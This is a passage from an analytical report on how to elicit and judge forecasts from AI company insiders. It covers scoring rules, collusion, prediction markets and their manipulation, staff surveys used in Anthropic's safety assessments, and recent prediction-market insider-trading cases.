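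Concern for reputation distorts forecasts less when there is no strong consensus. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, using a laboratory experiment in which participants wanted evaluators to think they were well informed. As the theory predicts, participants reported honestly more often when the outcome was more uncertain. This suggests that a manager at an AI company should worry most about forecasts of quantities that everyone thinks they can already predict, because that is where an employee with surprising evidence most risks their reputation by disagreeing.

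The incentive to exaggerate in a forecasting contest can help the elicitor. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, studied a contest in which each forecaster has some shared and some private information, and the closest forecast wins. They found that exaggeration makes the average forecast more accurate than honest reporting would. An average of honest forecasts counts the shared information once for every forecaster, and exaggeration partly corrects this.

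Suppose spending in the example turns out to be $70bn, and errors in the insiders' private evidence cancel out across a large group. Honest forecasts then average $65bn, while contest forecasts average $66.2bn. If everyone instead reports like the insider who wants to impress their manager, the average is $62.5bn. Over many such questions, the contest raises the mean squared error of each person's forecast by about 6% but lowers that of the group's average by about 42%.

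An elicitor who has honest forecasts and knows what information people share can do even better. Here they would double the honest average's distance from $60bn, which gives exactly $70bn. Witkowski and colleagues note that established methods for combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages and can use honest reports. Exaggeration also magnifies any error insiders share, such as a mistake in a planning document they have all read. Exaggeration is a useful side effect of a contest if the elicitor was going to take a plain average anyway, but it is not a good reason to hold one.

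### When insiders agree on a joint answer

Paying each insider separately by the CRPS removes the contest, but it lets them profit by colluding. Suppose n insiders would report G₁ to Gₙ, and write Ḡ for the average of those distributions. At every threshold x, and for every outcome y,

Σ(Gᵢ(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² = Σ(Gᵢ(x) − Ḡ(x))² + n(Ḡ(x) − 1{y ≤ x})².

The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average add up to zero. Integrating over x turns the left side into the group's total CRPS. The last term on the right becomes the total CRPS if everyone reports Ḡ. By agreeing to do so, the insiders therefore reduce their total loss by

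Σ∫(Gᵢ(x) − Ḡ(x))² dx.

The outcome y doesn't appear in this expression, so they make the same gain whatever the company spends.

For example, suppose the insider believes spending is equally likely to be anywhere between $40bn and $80bn, and a colleague believes it is equally likely to be anywhere between $60bn and $100bn. The gap between their cumulative distributions rises from 0 to 0.5 between $40bn and $60bn, stays there until $80bn, and falls back to 0 at $100bn. The integral of the squared gap is 8.33. Each insider's distribution is half the gap away from the average, so the saving is half the integral, or 4.17. At $1,000 per unit of loss, the pair gains about $4,170 without taking any risk.

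They would still have to agree on how to divide the money. In the insider's own view, giving up the honest report for the average costs them $2,083 and saves the colleague $6,250. The colleague thinks the reverse. They can solve this by settling up afterwards as if each had reported honestly, then splitting the extra $4,170. (Each then has a reason to exaggerate their disagreement when they make the deal, since that makes the sum they split look larger.)

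Collusion makes the elicitor pay more and learn less. If they wanted only the average distribution, the extra cost is the only harm, since Ḡ is what they would have calculated from the honest reports. But they now see two insiders who agree on a median of $70bn, and have no reason to ask why one of them had ruled out anything above $80bn. They also can't tell collusion from two insiders honestly sharing their evidence and coming to agree.

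The quantile score has the same weakness in a milder form. If two insiders with honest medians of $60bn and $80bn both report $70bn, their combined payment never falls. It stays the same if spending is outside that range, and rises the most, by $10,000, if spending is exactly $70bn.

Kilgour and Gerchak's payments have a fixed total, so a whole group can't gain by colluding, but part of a group can. If the pair in the example has one honest colleague, colluding gains them about $2,080 between them, all of it at the colleague's expense. With seven more honest colleagues, the pair would gain about $3,700.

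Fixed totals also bring back the incentive to keep information secret, since each insider earns more when the others forecast badly. Sempere and Lawsen suggest instead paying each insider according to both their own score and the score of the group's combined forecast. To encourage cooperation, Lichtendahl and Winkler had earlier proposed joint scores, modelled on how partners share business, and showed that they were strictly proper. Sempere and Lawsen warn that their own version works only if the score is itself the payment, because the reason to cooperate disappears if the score determines each person's share of a fixed prize. An elicitor with a fixed budget can therefore deter collusion by the whole group or reward people for helping each other, but will struggle to do both.

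In a small team, the simplest precaution is to collect each person's forecast privately before they discuss the question, and ask for a second forecast afterwards. People can still collude before the first round, but only if they know the question is coming.

### Markets and betting pools

A company can let people bet instead of asking them for distributions. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if a stated event happens. If each interval of spending has a contract that pays $1 when spending falls in that interval, the contract's price gives a rough probability for the interval. A betting pool works similarly. People put tickets on the intervals they favour, and those who chose the right interval share the pot in proportion to the tickets they have there.

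Suppose staff place 1,000 tickets at $1 each, as follows.

| Spending | Tickets | Implied probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50bn | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| $50bn to $60bn | 250 | 25% | 45% |
| $60bn to $70bn | 300 | 30% | 75% |
| Above $70bn | 250 | 25% | 100% |

The last column is a distribution that the RPS can score, and its median is about $61.7bn if the probability is spread evenly within each interval. Anyone who disagrees with the distribution can expect to profit. An insider who thinks there is a 35% chance that spending will exceed $70bn expects a ticket on that interval to return $1.40, since it would pay $4 if it won. As they buy more tickets, the implied probability rises and the expected return falls. Nobody has to state a probability or understand a scoring rule, although people who are cautious or have few tickets may stop buying before the pool reflects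 what they know.

Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott tried such a market at Hewlett-Packard in the late 1990s and described it in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002). At most a few dozen employees traded contracts on ranges of future sales. Eight cases had an official company forecast, and the market's forecast was closer in six of them. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since if the two methods were equally good, the market would still be closer in six or more of the eight cases about 14% of the time.

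Gillen, Plott and Shum ran a much longer trial at Intel (*A Pari-mutuel-like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*, 2017). Participants in a betting pool bet on which interval sales would fall in. In an ordinary pool, people with good information tend to wait until the last minute to keep others from copying them, so the design gave participants a reason to buy early. The resulting distributions were often more accurate than Intel's internal forecasts, especially for the near future.

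The broadest evidence comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), which covers Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. The markets improved on expert forecasts at all three, with mean squared errors up to 25% lower. If traders already know the official forecast, a result like this means that the market adds something to it, but the company may still need its forecasters.

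Google raffled prizes among its traders and gave more tickets to those with larger play-money balances. Witkowski and colleagues explain that this is better than a prize for the largest balance, which gives traders a reason to gamble on finishing first. If a trader's chance of winning is proportional to their balance, they do best by maximizing their expected balance.

Google's prices nevertheless overstated the chance of outcomes that would be good for Google. An earlier study of the same markets by Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that new employees were more likely to bet optimistically, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. That looks more like enthusiasm than strategy, because a trader would gain little by inflating a price on those days in particular. The bias also shrank over time, as experienced traders bet against it. An AI company that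 has recently hired most of its staff might have fewer experienced traders to correct the bias.

### Pushing the price

An insider who wants a bigger budget can also trade in a market to raise its forecast. In the pool above, suppose they agree with the implied probabilities but buy another 100 tickets on spending above $70bn. The implied median rises from $61.7bn to $63.3bn. They expect to lose about $21 on the tickets, but if the finance committee acts on the median and the insider gains $100 for each extra $1bn, as before, the higher median earns them $167.

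Their purchase also makes every other interval a good bet. A ticket on spending below $50bn now returns $1.10 on average, so colleagues who notice can profit by buying such tickets, which pushes the median back down. Whether manipulation works depends on how many people are paying attention and how sure they are that the price is wrong.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a reason to push prices up. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market remained as accurate as it was without manipulators. This correction may be less reliable outside the laboratory, where traders have other things to do and more time to lose interest.

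A much larger field experiment is less reassuring. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets and recorded prices every hour. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, more trading volume, and an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price. A staff market on next year's compute spending would usually lack all three.

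People can also move a price without trading much, by supplying false evidence. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 case in which an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator, Debbie Stabenow. On PredictIt, a public betting site, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as little as 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist who looked into the poll thought its creators mainly wanted to fool the press, so they may not have profited from the fall.

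Inside a company, the equivalent would be a misleading remark about a supplier contract or an unpublished test result, and colleagues would have more reason to believe it because the speaker was in a position to know. The company can limit the damage by giving all traders the same basic facts before the market opens and by barring people who control the outcome from trading. It may also need rules about staff using inside knowledge to bet in public markets. If a committee will act on the price, it can use the average over several weeks instead of the latest figure, so a manipulator has to keep paying to hold the price up while colleagues bet against them.

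## What AI company staff have been asked, and how they have used what they know

Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and relied on their opinions because most of its tests of independent work by AI had become too easy to rule much out. METR's review of the survey does not mention scoring the answers or paying for accuracy.

### Sixteen opinions of Claude Opus 4.6

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey's title included ASL-4, the level in Anthropic's safety policy that was at issue. Staff were told in the opening line that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The question was in a table labelled as covering abilities "that we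 don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Eleven people gave the lowest answer. Anthropic followed up with the other five by direct message, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate because one person never answered the question directly, although Anthropic said that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed saying that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one didn't answer directly. It dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

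METR rated each of its other concerns about the survey as minor or significant.

| Concern | METR's rating | What METR recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Add an answer such as "<1%", or accept any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Track other evidence too, such as algorithmic efficiency |
| The wording may encourage low answers | Minor | Use neutral wording |
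| Only people with higher answers got follow-up messages | Minor | No specific remedy |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Ask more people, and say how long each had used the model |

The choice of answers was a bigger problem than the number of people. The results would have been identical whether all 16 believed the chance was 1% or all 16 believed it was 45%, but only the first belief would support what Anthropic was trying to show, that the risk was very low. A larger sample wouldn't have helped with this, although 15 people is also very few. Even if they were a random sample of a large research staff, their unanimity would be consistent with up to 18% of their colleagues disagreeing, at the 95% confidence level.

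Following up only with people who gave one of the answers can bias a result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of 16 people really think the chance is above 50%, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people then give the higher answer, three of them by mistake. If the company contacts those six and clears up the mistakes, three higher answers remain. The true number is four, but the company never contacts the person who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. Contacting everyone, or a random selection from both groups, would avoid this bias.

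The staff also knew what their answers would help to decide. In the running example, an insider paid by the CRPS could move a reported probability from 25% to just below a 20% trigger for less than $2, and an insider who isn't scored loses no money by distorting an answer. But it isn't obvious which way Anthropic's staff would have wanted to distort theirs, since someone eager to release the model had a reason to answer low and someone who wanted stricter safeguards had a reason to answer high. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. The survey's design allowed biased answers, but there is no evidence that anyone gave one.

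METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied mostly on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and several months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

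Even a perfect forecast on the survey question would have left part of the risk unexamined. METR pointed out that AI systems could greatly accelerate AI research without completely replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR was also not fully independent, because its agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR hopes to remove the veto from future agreements.

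### A fourfold gain in productivity

Anthropic published a different kind of staff estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The model's system card (the document in which a company describes a new model and its tests) reported that the model made staff about four times as productive. Anthropic said it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the public can't tell what "4x more productive" means, because Anthropic released almost no details of the survey. It could mean that the company would be just as well off if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. It could also mean that staff would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI, which is a much weaker claim because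 people take on different tasks when they have AI.

The essay's author works out what the stronger meaning would imply. In a simple model, the speed of AI research is proportional to

(speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The author attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The author considers exponents on staff speed from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling, so people who agreed that staff were four times as fast could still disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

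A figure like this can change forecasts by years. The author's median forecast for AI that can take over coding was four years, but would have fallen to about 1.3 years if the stronger meaning were true. The author didn't believe the stronger meaning and guessed that AI made staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by the formula above would speed up progress by only about 18%. The author also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would estimate the staff speedup as closer to 1.5 times than to four.

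Anthropic wrote that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research finds this hard to believe if "productivity" means the speed of staff, since by its formula a gain of about 5.3-fold would be enough. The two figures are easier to reconcile if the staff survey mostly measured general impressions, and Redwood asks Anthropic to say so if it did.

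METR (2026) describes the Mythos survey as a 130-person poll on Slack. METR ran its own, more detailed survey between February and April 2026, asking 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers how much AI tools helped them. The median person said they worked three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

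An example from METR shows how a large gain in speed can add little value. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week building a website with AI, and would have needed 30 times as long without it. If AI made no difference to the rest of their work, doing the same tasks without it would have taken

0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9

weeks. The researcher could honestly report an almost fourfold gain, even though they would never have built the website without AI and hardly needed it.

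METR doubts that even the more careful answers are accurate. In an experiment in early 2025, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR's best guess is that this knowledge made them more realistic, but it acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or may do different work. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see what they had produced, it was confident that they were exaggerating.

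The survey results show that an honest person's answer can double depending on whether the question is about speed or value. They can't show what the Mythos figure should have been, because most respondents weren't AI company insiders and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

A scoring rule couldn't easily improve such estimates, because nobody observes how much the same person would have achieved without AI. METR asked people to predict their gains for March 2027 (the median was 2.5) and would like to ask the same people again, partly to encourage discipline. Asking again is a useful check as long as no money depends on the answers. If METR paid people for matching their predictions, respondents could collect the full reward by repeating last year's number.

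METR also asked how much salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. It thinks this evidence is weak, partly because an employer gets most of the benefit of an employee's tools. For a future survey, METR suggests taking some people's tools away for a month with some probability, so that the question has real consequences.

METR recommends asking managers or researchers who study productivity, while the Redwood Research author would most like to hear from employees who understand exactly what each measure means and are interested in forecasting. Both would rather have knowledgeable answers than a representative sample. But managers who approved the spending on AI tools may want to believe that it paid off, and people interested in AI forecasting may have publicly committed to a view. Redwood also suggests that an outside body run the same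 survey at every company, which would at least keep the companies from choosing the wording and deciding which answers to query.

### An outside panel

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which staff had much less reason to worry about how their employer would use their answers. The final sample included 27 professionals from companies that build or apply the most advanced AI models, 25 AI policy professionals, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public. All of them forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, giving a median for each economic quantity and, for some quantities, the 10% and 90% quantiles.

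The industry professionals earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and the survey took participants eight hours on average. The experts could also win one of ten $500 prizes for the best explanations of their forecasts. No part of the pay depended on whether the forecasts came true, which would have been impractical for 2050 anyway. The prizes gave people a reason to explain themselves well, but a persuasive explanation can accompany a poor forecast. (Participants reported their own hours, so an expert who claimed ten hours instead of five would have earned an extra $500, as much as a prize.)

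If AI company staff exaggerate the importance of AI, it should show up in forecasts of economic growth.

| Forecast of annual GDP growth (median) | AI experts | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Five years to 2050 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Five years to 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
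| Five years to 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The AI experts' forecasts for 2030 were nearly the same as everyone else's, even though their field would benefit if people expected to get richer from AI. Their forecasts for 2050 were higher than the other groups', especially in the scenario where AI progress is rapid. The difference could reflect bias or knowledge that economists lack. Like every other group, the AI experts considered rapid progress the least likely of the survey's three scenarios.

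These figures are weaker evidence about company staff than they seem, because Karger and colleagues combined the industry and policy professionals into one group of "AI experts" for most of their analyses. If nearly all the industry staff had made extremely high forecasts for 2030, the combined median would probably have risen, but a smaller bias could easily go unnoticed. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

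Karger and colleagues also contacted people about their answers but, unlike Anthropic, did so because of logical errors, such as scenario probabilities that didn't add up to 100% or a forecast for one scenario that contradicted the overall forecast. They let people revise their answers, which made little difference to the group results. A check like this can catch mistakes in either direction, so it is much less likely to push the results towards what the researchers hoped to find.

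The drawback of asking AI company staff about the whole economy is that they have little private information about it. A researcher who has seen an unreleased model's test results knows something valuable about next year's benchmark scores, but that knowledge is much less useful for forecasting GDP growth in 2050. Staff are also most likely to have a stake or a duty of confidentiality on the questions where they could help most.

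### Spending figures for investors

Companies themselves forecast compute spending when they raise money or report to shareholders, but nobody pays them according to a score. If the company in the running example tells investors it will spend $75bn and then spends $60bn, it may lose some of their trust, but it faces no agreed penalty.

The figure also has to serve several purposes at once. The company might give a high number to persuade suppliers to build more capacity, or a low one to reassure investors who worry that it will run out of cash. An outsider who sees only the number can't tell which reason applies.

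If the company later lowers its forecast to $60bn, its managers may have changed their minds about how much computing power they need, or they may only be trying to convince a different audience. The two figures may also count different things, such as contracts signed and cash paid out. An outside researcher should record what each figure covers, for which period, and who received it before treating a revision as evidence about AI progress.

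The researcher can still score both figures afterwards, but a company largely decides its own spending, so a perfect score may show only that it stuck to its budget. Private staff forecasts from the day of the first announcement would be more informative. If their median was already $60bn, the company probably didn't base its $75bn figure on its employees' best guess.

### Betting on what the company knows

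Some employees have found a much more direct way to earn money from what they know. By February 2026, OpenAI had dismissed an employee who, according to an executive's internal message, had used confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired's original report, says OpenAI named neither the person nor the trades. The dismissal followed a company investigation rather than a court case.

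Other people may have done the same without being noticed. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* mentions an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, that flagged 77 bets on OpenAI-related events since March 2023 as suspicious, based on signs such as a new account or an unusually large stake. Those signs are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that anyone had inside information, because among thousands of bettors some newcomers will bet heavily and win by luck.

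Platforms also enforce rules. Kalshi, another prediction market, fined a video editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000, with near-perfect success, on markets about the YouTube star MrBeast's videos. Kalshi concluded that he "likely had access" to inside information, and MrBeast's company, which employed him, then fired him (Associated Press, 2026).

The largest case involving a technology company's own information is still an allegation. In May 2026, US authorities charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with fraud and money laundering. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026), he is accused of looking up Google's unpublished list of the year's most-searched people, risking about $2.7m on Polymarket and making about $1.2m. Google told Broadband Breakfast (*Google Employee Accused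 of Insider Trading on Polymarket*, 2026) that he had used a tool available to all employees, and called such bets a serious breach of its policies. If any employee could look up the list, everyone at Google was an insider on that question.

Spagnuolo has asked a judge to dismiss the case. According to TecnoAndroid's *Polymarket, la difesa dell’ingegnere Google*, his lawyers don't deny that he used internal data. They argue that he was gambling, not trading financial instruments, and that US law doesn't cover bets by an Italian living in Zurich.

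People outside a company can also know its secrets. Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (September 2026) covers an alleged case at an accounting firm. An AI company's auditors, chip suppliers and outside model testers could all know something worth betting on.

### What the law covers so far

The most important ruling so far came in the prosecution of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier. Prosecutors accuse him of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket from classified plans to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. He has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection was due to begin in early December 2026, according to Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită*.

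On 26 October 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charges. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge accepted a theory familiar from share trading, that someone who receives confidential information in a position of trust commits fraud by secretly trading on it for personal gain. The judge found that US commodities law, which covers many financial contracts other than shares, also prohibits this. The ruling doesn't decide whether Van Dyke did it, and judges in other cases don't have to follow it.

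The commodities fraud charge also requires the bets to count as "swaps", a type of financial contract, and the judge left that question for trial. According to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026), prosecutors must show that the events had a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Prosecutors argue that investors in Venezuelan debt could have used the contracts to protect themselves against losses. A contract on an AI company's compute spending would seem to meet this test more easily than one on the most-searched person of the year, since chip suppliers could use it to insure against a fall in orders.

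Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which doesn't depend on the definition of a swap and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The information must count as property, and an appeals court ruled in 2025 that a company's confidential information qualifies only if it has commercial value to the company. An unreleased benchmark result probably has such value, because companies use these results to promote new models. National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* points out that the complaints against Spagnuolo describe in detail how Google profits from controlling the release of its search rankings. It may therefore still be unsettled whether breaking a confidentiality policy is enough by itself.

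Meanwhile, regulators are tightening supervision. On 23 November 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees these markets in the United States, issued permanent rules on how markets and brokers report data about some event contracts. It had earlier proposed classifying certain event contracts as swaps, according to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*. Better data should make unusual bets easier to trace, but the requirements take effect in stages, some not before July 2027.

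### Paying staff and publishing their forecasts

OpenAI's rule prohibits employees from using confidential company information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". Read literally, it would also cover payments from outside researchers for accurate forecasts. In the running example, the extra $3,333 that the insider earns on average by reading the contracts would come entirely from confidential information. An hourly fee like the one Karger and colleagues paid avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the insider knows.

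Even an unpaid forecast can reveal a secret. An insider who reports a range as narrow as $74bn to $76bn reveals that the company's plans are nearly settled. An outside elicitor who wants honest answers to such questions needs the company's permission, and a company that grants permission may also want to choose who answers or check the answers first.

A company that pays its own staff for accuracy has authorized them to use its information, so the payments don't raise the same problem of trust. But the payments can make betting on public markets more tempting, because they encourage staff to look things up. Suppose the insider reads the contracts and learns that spending will exceed $60bn. Their probability that it will exceed $70bn rises from 25% to 50%. If a public market still charges 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if spending exceeds $70bn, $20,000 buys 80,000 of them, with an expected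 profit of $20,000. That is six times what the insider earns under the company's score for reading the contracts. Buying so many would push up the price and reduce the profit. Even so, a company that starts scoring forecasts should explicitly ban such bets and limit who can see the underlying documents.

Publishing forecasts gives a dishonest insider another way to profit. Suppose they hold 10,000 of those contracts and know that the company will publish their forecast. They report a 35% chance, instead of 25%, that spending will exceed $70bn. This costs them about $13 under the CRPS if they change the rest of their distribution as little as possible. If the market price rises by half as much as the reported probability, or five cents, they can sell their contracts for an extra $500.

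Anyone who sees the forecasts before publication, including the people who run the survey, could also trade on them. The company can reduce this risk by letting as few people as possible see the answers, announcing the publication time in advance, and requiring everyone involved to declare any related bets. It can also publish the median of a dozen forecasts instead of each person's own, so that one insider has much less influence on the price and readers can't easily tell who knows about which contract.

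## Telling strategic reports from honest mistakes, and designing the questions

A record of forecast errors can't show by itself that anyone misreported, because people with nothing to gain also make large errors, sometimes in the same direction for years. Suppose a company finds that, over several years of staff forecasts, spending fell short of the median forecast three times out of four. Staff may have inflated their forecasts to get bigger budgets, or they may have made honest mistakes.

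### How far off honest forecasts can be

Developers in the METR trial overestimated how much time AI saved them, even though they were judging their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, yet afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They earned $150 an hour whatever they said, and they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

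Outside experts did even worse. The 34 economists forecast a 39% cut on average, and the 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, forecast 38%. If a stake in AI's success had driven the machine-learning experts' forecasts, those forecasts should have been more optimistic than the economists'.

The experts even had a financial reason to be accurate. Most would be paid $50 minus $50 times the squared error, but never less than zero. They were forecasting a ratio, the time taken without AI divided by the time taken with it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the floor at zero made the rule improper. Suppose an expert sees a 90% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 3. Without the floor, their best answer would be the mean, 1.2. With it, they earn $45 on average by saying 1 and $43.20 by saying 1.2, because both answers earn nothing if the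 ratio is 3. The floor probably mattered little here, since a typical forecast would still have earned about $20.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger. A belief that was badly wrong in early 2025 may have been about right a year later. If so, an elicitor who adjusted these programmers' forecasts by the size of their first error would have made them worse.

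Executives make a different kind of mistake by giving ranges that are too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked US finance executives every quarter from 2001 to 2011 for the 10% and 90% quantiles of the stock market's return over the next year. The return fell between the two only 36% of the time, instead of the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, compared with 42.2 points for the corresponding range of past returns.

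None of these executives could move the market, and about half didn't give their names, so they had little reason to show off. The direction of the misses also suggests that the executives were honest. Returns fell below the interval 31% of the time and above it 33% of the time, but if the executives had a stake in forecasting high or low, most of the misses would have been on one side. Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether the executives were just bad at estimating, by asking how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1m by doubling it every year (the answer is 20). Those who guessed badly were no more likely to give narrow intervals.

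Executives have much better information about their own firms. *Surveying business uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2022) describes a monthly survey of about 1,750 US firms. Each executive picks five possible outcomes for the firm's sales growth, employment or investment over the next year and gives each one a probability. The expected growth rates predicted actual growth well, and executives who reported more uncertainty later made larger errors.

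Barrero (2022), in *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs*, found that US managers' forecasts of sales growth were not too high on average. But managers underestimated how much growth would vary, and were too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad. An AI company that has had several good years in a row could therefore collect a long run of inflated forecasts from honest staff.

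### Outsiders' forecasts of AI progress

People who follow AI closely have forecast benchmarks fairly well and revenue badly. The table shows results from a survey of 421 volunteers, mostly junior AI professionals, who forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the answers.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
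|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |

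The forecasters had no known stake in these numbers. They guessed barely half the true revenue, even though half of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030, a belief that might have led them to guess too high. Their intervals were much better than the finance executives', but only about 40% of respondents gave usable ones, and everyone who answered a given question was forecasting the same result.

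Part of the revenue error came from the question itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7bn that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch puts the year-end total at about $6.4bn. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1bn from the first figure and $19.2bn from the second. Both are far too low, so the old figure explains only some of the error.

The forecasts for 2026 also look too low, as with the LiveCodeBench Pro result described earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure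 of 3 hours 6 minutes for one model. An insider who had known about that model and forecast five hours could easily have seemed to be exaggerating their company's progress.

### Four tests for strategic reports

The table lists four tests, with the main assumption behind each and the amount of data it might need. The sample sizes are calculated for the running example and give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

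| Test | Main assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often outcomes fall below the reported median | Insiders' beliefs are accurate on average | 200 resolved forecasts if they report their 60% quantile, 20 if they report their 80% quantile |
| Compare named and anonymous reports | Anonymity removes the stake and changes nothing else | 64 people in each group, no resolved forecasts |
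| Change the same people's stakes | Their information stays the same | 15 people, no resolved forecasts |
| Look for probability piled up at a limit or trigger | Insiders don't disguise it | One report to raise suspicion, about 40 to test for it |

The counting test is a simple version of a method from *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, by Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005). They assume that the forecasts are rational and estimate which loss the forecasts minimize, instead of choosing a loss and testing whether the forecasts minimize it. If the loss grows by a fixed amount per unit of error in each direction, the best report is a quantile, and the share of outcomes at or below the report shows which one. For the insider who gains $100 for each extra $1bn reported, and therefore reports $64bn instead of $60bn, spending would be at or below the report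 60% of the time.

An honest insider whose median is always $4bn too high would produce the same 60%. To tell the two apart, Elliott and his co-authors also test whether the errors depend on anything the forecaster already knew. An insider with a steady stake should forecast too high about equally often in all conditions. One who makes the mistake Barrero found might forecast too high 80% of the time after a good year and 40% of the time after a bad one, which also averages 60% if good and bad years are equally common. Detecting that difference would take about 50 resolved forecasts. But stakes can change with conditions too, for example if teams fight harder for money after a bad year.

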